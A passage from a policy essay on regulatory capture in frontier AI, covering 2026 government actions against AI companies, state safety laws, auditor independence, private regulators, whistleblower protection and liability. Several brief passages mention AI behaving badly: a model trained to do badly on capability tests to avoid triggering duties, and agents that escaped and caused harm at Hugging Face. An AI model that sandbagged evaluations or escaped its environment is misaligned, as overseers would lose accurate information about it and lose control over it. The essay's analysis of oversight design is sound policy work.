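OpenAI's next release is his best evidence. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the press reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release. Compliance was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused such a request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said at the time that such an access process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

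The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion as Conner in June, from the other side of politics. Two interventions in one month are fairly little evidence of a system, though, and the framework could turn out to be milder in ordinary cases. Outsiders can't check, because the administration didn't publish the framework after completing it in early August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding the details in November.

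An ordinary licensing law would specify which models need approval and what a company has to prove, and would let the company appeal against a refusal. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a test that may be classified. The large companies that attended a White House meeting have agreed to the framework, but much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds or who counts as a "trusted partner", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). This secrecy could favour established companies over new ones even if nobody intended it. Conner also fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Companies would then have a strong reason to seek the president's favour, and outsiders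 would find this harder to observe than lobbying over a bill.

The FRONTIER Act would give some of these decisions a legal basis. Officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. The Secretary would have to tell Congress within three days and justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. But until a preliminary order became final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A suspension as long as the 19 days Anthropic's models were unavailable could therefore begin and end within the 45-day preliminary period without ordinary court review. A president could also give a different national security reason for restricting a model and claim that the emergency-order requirement didn't apply.

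### What the government gained and lost by acting quickly

The letter to Anthropic came ten days after Trump's order, whereas almost 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. The government can evidently act against a leading AI company within days if senior officials are alarmed and have an existing statute they can use, so slow legislation doesn't leave it helpless in an emergency. The episode also counts against the idea that the industry controls this administration, which had promised to keep out of the companies' way.

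The administration acted quickly because it skipped most of the steps that make lawmaking slow. Companies had no draft to weaken, but there was also no public evidence, vote or general standard. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's interventions as a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry case by case without clear rules. The letter to Anthropic created no duty for any other developer, so a rival with equally weak safeguards could have kept selling its model until officials noticed.

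Politics may also have affected the choice of target. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Conner accepts that the controls may have been justified, but thinks the administration's record of punishing opponents leaves little reason to trust it. A safety power that officials can use against a company they dislike without having to explain why is a poor substitute for a law.

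### How much of the delay came from industry

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed published safety plans by about a year and outside audits by about two. The bill would have required developers to publish plans from 2025 and undergo audits from 2026. Instead, the requirement to publish plans took effect in 2026, and the audit requirement will take effect in 2028. No state has brought back the bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

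Scientific uncertainty explains part of this. In 2024 nobody could say precisely how a developer should prove that a model was safe, and a vague duty backed by large fines might have led companies to spend more on lawyers than on safety. But that uncertainty doesn't explain why New York cut its maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, or why Wiener removed audits that only had to compare a company's conduct with its own promises. Both changes reduced what the law could cost a company, and the most likely reasons for them are industry pressure and the governors' wish to keep AI companies in their states.

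Partisanship explains very little in California and New York, where Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers. It matters more at the federal level, because Republican leaders controlled the timetable and Trump had revoked Biden's safety rules. Even there, it can't explain the 99–1 vote against the moratorium, or why a bill with sponsors from both parties has so far failed.

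Federalism slowed a national rule because Congress couldn't agree on what the states should give up in return for one. But it also let states pass their own binding safety laws, which frontier developers now face. The companies' defeat of SB 1047 might have ended the matter for years if states hadn't kept legislating, but California tried again within months, and Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped.

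The evidence that companies slowed or weakened safety rules is therefore fairly strong for the states and weak for Congress. In California and New York, companies probably helped to delay safety duties by a year or two and to remove those that could have stopped a model's release. In Congress, their clearest campaign failed, and the FRONTIER Act has been before the House for less than five months. If the bill is reintroduced in 2027 and stalls even though its sponsors have the votes, industry influence will be a much more plausible explanation than it is today.

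## What could limit capture while companies race

Racing leads to capture when companies want weaker rules, officials depend on those companies, and the weaker rules harm the public. A remedy can work by preventing any one of these. Most proposed remedies come from slower-moving industries, such as banking, medicines and pollution control, and few have been seriously tested even there. Nearly all would also create a new office or profession that companies could try to capture.

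### Public experts with a right to look

A government depends less on what AI companies tell it if it can test their models itself. To do that, it needs skilled people, computing power and a legal right to examine unreleased models.

Higher pay would help, and companies could fund it instead of taxpayers. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviews of their products. A levy of 0.1% on a company with Anthropic's recent revenue would raise about $68 million a year, nearly seven times the budget of the American testing centre. But the drug fees came with deadlines for the reviews. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although FDA officials disputed the data. Racing AI companies would probably care much more about short deadlines than about low fees.

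Secondments are cheaper, and an engineer who spends a year in an agency brings up-to-date knowledge. But an engineer who expects to return to the same company has a reason not to annoy it. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the government cannot fill some roles without outside money, which companies can supply. An agency could reduce this conflict of interest by paying the salary itself and keeping seconded staff away from their employer's models.

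An agency also needs its own computing power. If it runs its tests on a company's machines, the company may learn what the tests are and train its next model to pass them.

A legal right of access has to include a way to settle disputes over what is relevant. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for outside evaluators that would also suit a public agency. The evaluator writes down what it needs before testing starts. The company may object and offer an alternative, and an arbitrator decides. If evidence is still missing, the report lists what the evaluator could not assess. A company that hid three failed tests would then receive a public finding of "insufficient evidence" instead of a clean result.

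### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors can check a company's claims without a large public agency, but a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit an audit every year. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

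Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half of them to a system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
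- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system cut this to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

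The four changes were introduced together, so we don't know how much each one contributed. A law that copied only the central fund might achieve much less. AI is also harder to audit than a chimney. A second inspector can measure the same gas from a chimney against a fixed limit. A second team could also repeat a sample of an AI auditor's tests, but there is less agreement on what counts as a pass.

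Kalkar and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI. Companies would have to pay into a pooled fund, and an independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also suggests payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, but it recommends no particular payment model because there is so little evidence.

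Changing who pays auditors would not be enough. Brundage and colleagues point out that even unpaid evaluators depend on a company's goodwill to see its next model, so access would have to be compulsory. Perhaps only a few hundred auditors work full-time on frontier AI, and many of them share friends and opinions with the companies' staff, so assigning them at random would change little if they all think alike.

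Audits of single models can miss what a company does before release. After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) argues for auditing whole companies. Auditing whole companies suits a race because the most advanced models are often used only by their developer. However, some supporters of audits would also gain from them. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

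American law has so far done more to recognise auditors than to make them independent. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but names no authority to approve them. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency approve evaluators but does not require any company to use one.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

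Some reformers would let private bodies write the detailed rules as well as check compliance. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield, proposes that governments set the outcomes and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy one regulator's services. Competition between regulators would encourage cheaper and better methods, and a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence.

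Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield answer that the licence fixes the quality of regulation, so regulators can compete only on cost and convenience. This works if the government can observe the outcomes, but it often can't for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient regulator's clients face a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a strict regulator's clients face 0.1%. After ten years, the lenient regulator still has a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the strict one.

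*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay private regulators in an AI race. Careful regulators spend more and can detect unsafe work, while careless ones detect nothing. Companies know which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to work safely. The table uses a payment of 3 per company and an extra cost of 1 for careful regulation, and assumes that a careful regulator deters all unsafe work.

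| The government pays | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 3 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Unless the regulator missed unsafe work | 2 | 0 |

A regulator paid a bounty for each violation it catches loses money if it deters violations, because it has none to catch. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend the last scheme, which depends on the government finding out what the regulator missed. In this example, if the government discovers less than a third of the failures, being careless is again more profitable for the regulator. The government therefore still needs its own experts even if it uses private regulators. Bova and colleagues also warn that effective regulators would slow companies down needlessly if the true risk were low.

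Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make the system voluntary. A company that met a licensed body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If the government revoked a negligent body's licence, all its clients would lose their protection, so companies would have a reason to avoid lax bodies. But the government could be reluctant to revoke a licence that covered three of the largest AI companies, because doing so would expose them all to lawsuits at once and they would lobby together to prevent it.

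### A seat for public-interest groups

When regulators and companies deal with each other repeatedly, they learn to cooperate. This can make regulation cheaper and more effective, but it also makes capture easier. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) cites a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies prosecuted less if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back regularly and hired many inspectors from that industry. A regulator of frontier AI would probably fit this description closely.

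Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose limiting capture through tripartism, which lets a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, join the regulator's negotiations with a company, and sue the company under the same law if the regulator fails to act. If a regulator quietly let a developer postpone a safety fix until after a release, the group would know about the deal and could take the developer to court.

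A company could try to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore let other groups accuse it of selling out and replace it. This matters in AI because companies already fund advocacy. A group that received money from Anthropic might monitor OpenAI vigorously but Anthropic poorly.

Giving a public interest group full access to a regulator's information is harder to defend in AI than in workplace safety, one of Ayres and Braithwaite's main examples. The regulator's files could describe how to make a model help with a cyberattack, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A few members with security clearance could read such files, but the rest of the group would then have to trust them.

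Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simple version of tripartism to enforce settled rules and thought that writing new ones would need wider participation, but most of the fighting over AI is still about new rules. Their original article, *Tripartism* (1991), calls the case for tripartism "purely theoretical". *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that giving such groups regulatory powers probably wouldn't serve the general welfare. Of the three powers tripartism would give these groups, the power to sue seems the most useful for AI, because it still works when the regulator is unwilling to act.

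### Lobbying records and cooling-off periods

American lobbying reports don't show what companies ask for. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do much to limit industry influence. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings with policymakers might help slightly.

Publishing the text that companies send to legislators might do more to limit capture. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, critics found its weak points within days and the company promised to revise it. A rule requiring companies to publish such drafts would make such scrutiny routine. Companies could avoid the rule by making their requests orally, but detailed legal wording is hard to convey that way.

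Cooling-off periods limit how soon former officials can profit from their contacts. American law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but they can usually still take a job with a company and advise its lobbyists. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors who move to or from AI companies.

When AI companies are racing, a long ban on former officials joining them may deter researchers from ever working for the government, because they would fall too far behind. If a company releases a model every three months, someone who stays away for two years misses eight releases. Reiss (2012) argues that close ties between regulators and industry sometimes serve the public and sometimes harm it, so the effect has to be studied case by case. A narrower rule would probably work better than a long ban. A former official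 could join an AI company at once but would have to stay out of its dealings with the old agency, and officials negotiating for a job would have to stop working on that employer's models.

### Protecting employees who talk to evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator which tests a company ran and which results it left out. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect staff who tell an outside evaluator such as METR, the situation Tomek Korbak described after OpenAI dismissed him.

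A law could let any employee speak privately to an approved evaluator about safety, and make the company prove that a later dismissal had another cause. The evaluator would have to keep the company's information confidential, so employees could not use the law to pass secrets to a rival. The law would also have to protect employees' shares, which can be worth far more to an AI researcher than a salary. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees in its exit documents with the loss of vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

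This remedy needs little public money and no agreement on how to measure danger. But frightened employees may not trust it, especially if a lawsuit over a dismissal would take years.

### Rules that take effect automatically

Companies can delay a rule at every stage of legislation. Legislators could give them fewer chances to do so by deciding in advance what happens when AI reaches a certain capability. For example, a law could require strict security and a government inspection, without another vote, once a model can do a specified share of a company's research work. Companies might also lobby less fiercely against such a law, since they wouldn't know which of them would reach the threshold first.

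US banking law has included such triggers since 1991. In the 1980s, regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, partly under pressure from politicians. Congress then required regulators to act as a bank's capital fell, and generally to close or take over a bank within 90 days once its equity dropped to 2% of its assets. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found in 2011 that these triggers had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, because a bank's reported capital often falls only after the bank is already in trouble. An AI trigger based on released models would have the same flaw, so the tests would have to start during training.

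Companies have the most room for influence over the choice of measurement. Most AI laws use the amount of computing power used in training because it is easy to count. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers increasingly improve models by using more computing power when the models run, which a threshold based on initial training doesn't count. A test of a model's abilities measures the danger more directly but is easier to game. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and polluted less during them, and a developer could similarly train a model to do badly on a test if a high score would trigger costly duties.

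An independent body therefore needs to run the tests and be able to update them, including by lowering or raising thresholds. The law should also set a deadline after which the duties apply even if nobody has agreed on a test. Otherwise, companies could delay the rule by prolonging the argument over measurement.

### Why every company should be bound at once

Governments often phase in a rule, starting with a few companies. In a slow industry, this does little lasting harm to the companies that go first. If a product improves by 5% a year, a company that loses two months falls less than 1% behind. At the normal rate in Anthropic's example of AI progress, the same delay would leave a company facing a rival with about 1.4 times its effective scale of training. If progress had doubled in speed, the rival would have about 2.1 times.

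A rule that applied to some AI companies before others would give each company a strong reason to lobby to go last. It would also lose much of its safety benefit, because the exempt companies would keep racing. The shortage of auditors is a reason to stagger the rule, but Brundage and colleagues think the existing profession could probably provide less intensive audits widely. Starting all the companies on basic audits on the same day would be better than starting one company on thorough audits.

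A safety rule that takes effect at a set level of AI capability binds the leading company first. Rivals can catch up to that level, but they can't pass it without accepting the same duties.

Companies will trust a binding safety rule only if they know how capable their rivals' models are. An evaluator could publish how capable each company's best internal model is without revealing how the company built it. The regulator would learn of a danger before release, and each company would know whether its rivals were secretly racing ahead. Even a score with no other details could push a company that learned it was behind to speed up, so this disclosure works best alongside a rule that limits how the company can respond.

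### When a regulator may be worse than none

All of these remedies depend on a regulator that does more good than harm. Ball doubts that a single central agency would. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and any of these groups could press the agency for restrictions that protect jobs but have little to do with safety. Congress might also underfund the agency. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacks money and relies on outdated computer systems despite support from both parties. A president could also use the agency against a disfavoured company, as critics suspected when the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

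The main alternative to regulation by an agency is liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes. Companies would find liability harder to capture, because many different judges and juries apply it and none of them hopes for a job in the industry. Liability also lets the public benefit from the company's greater knowledge of the danger. A court doesn't have to know in advance which precautions are best, because the company chooses them and will pay if it gets them wrong.

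In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and when harm is rare enough that dealing with it afterwards costs less than supervising everyone. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell's criteria support both approaches for frontier AI, because companies understand the risks far better than regulators do but could cause more harm than any of them could pay for.

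Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $30 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the public would gain $70 billion from it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become disasters. This would help if such accidents came before a disaster and victims sued over them.

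Ball is sceptical of liability too, at least for misuse by customers. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and juries without technical knowledge would set unpredictable standards. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, and only about half of the money awarded reaches victims. But Ball would keep developers liable when their models escape and cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

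Liability and regulation can work together, and a weak regulator does the most damage when its approval replaces liability. If a lax evaluator's certificate protects a company from lawsuits, the public loses the courts' scrutiny and gets very little in return. Ball's safe harbour carries this risk. A Connecticut pilot programme that gives verified companies evidence to use in civil cases also carries it, to a lesser degree. A weak inspector whose approval gives no legal protection may waste money and create false confidence, but victims can still sue.
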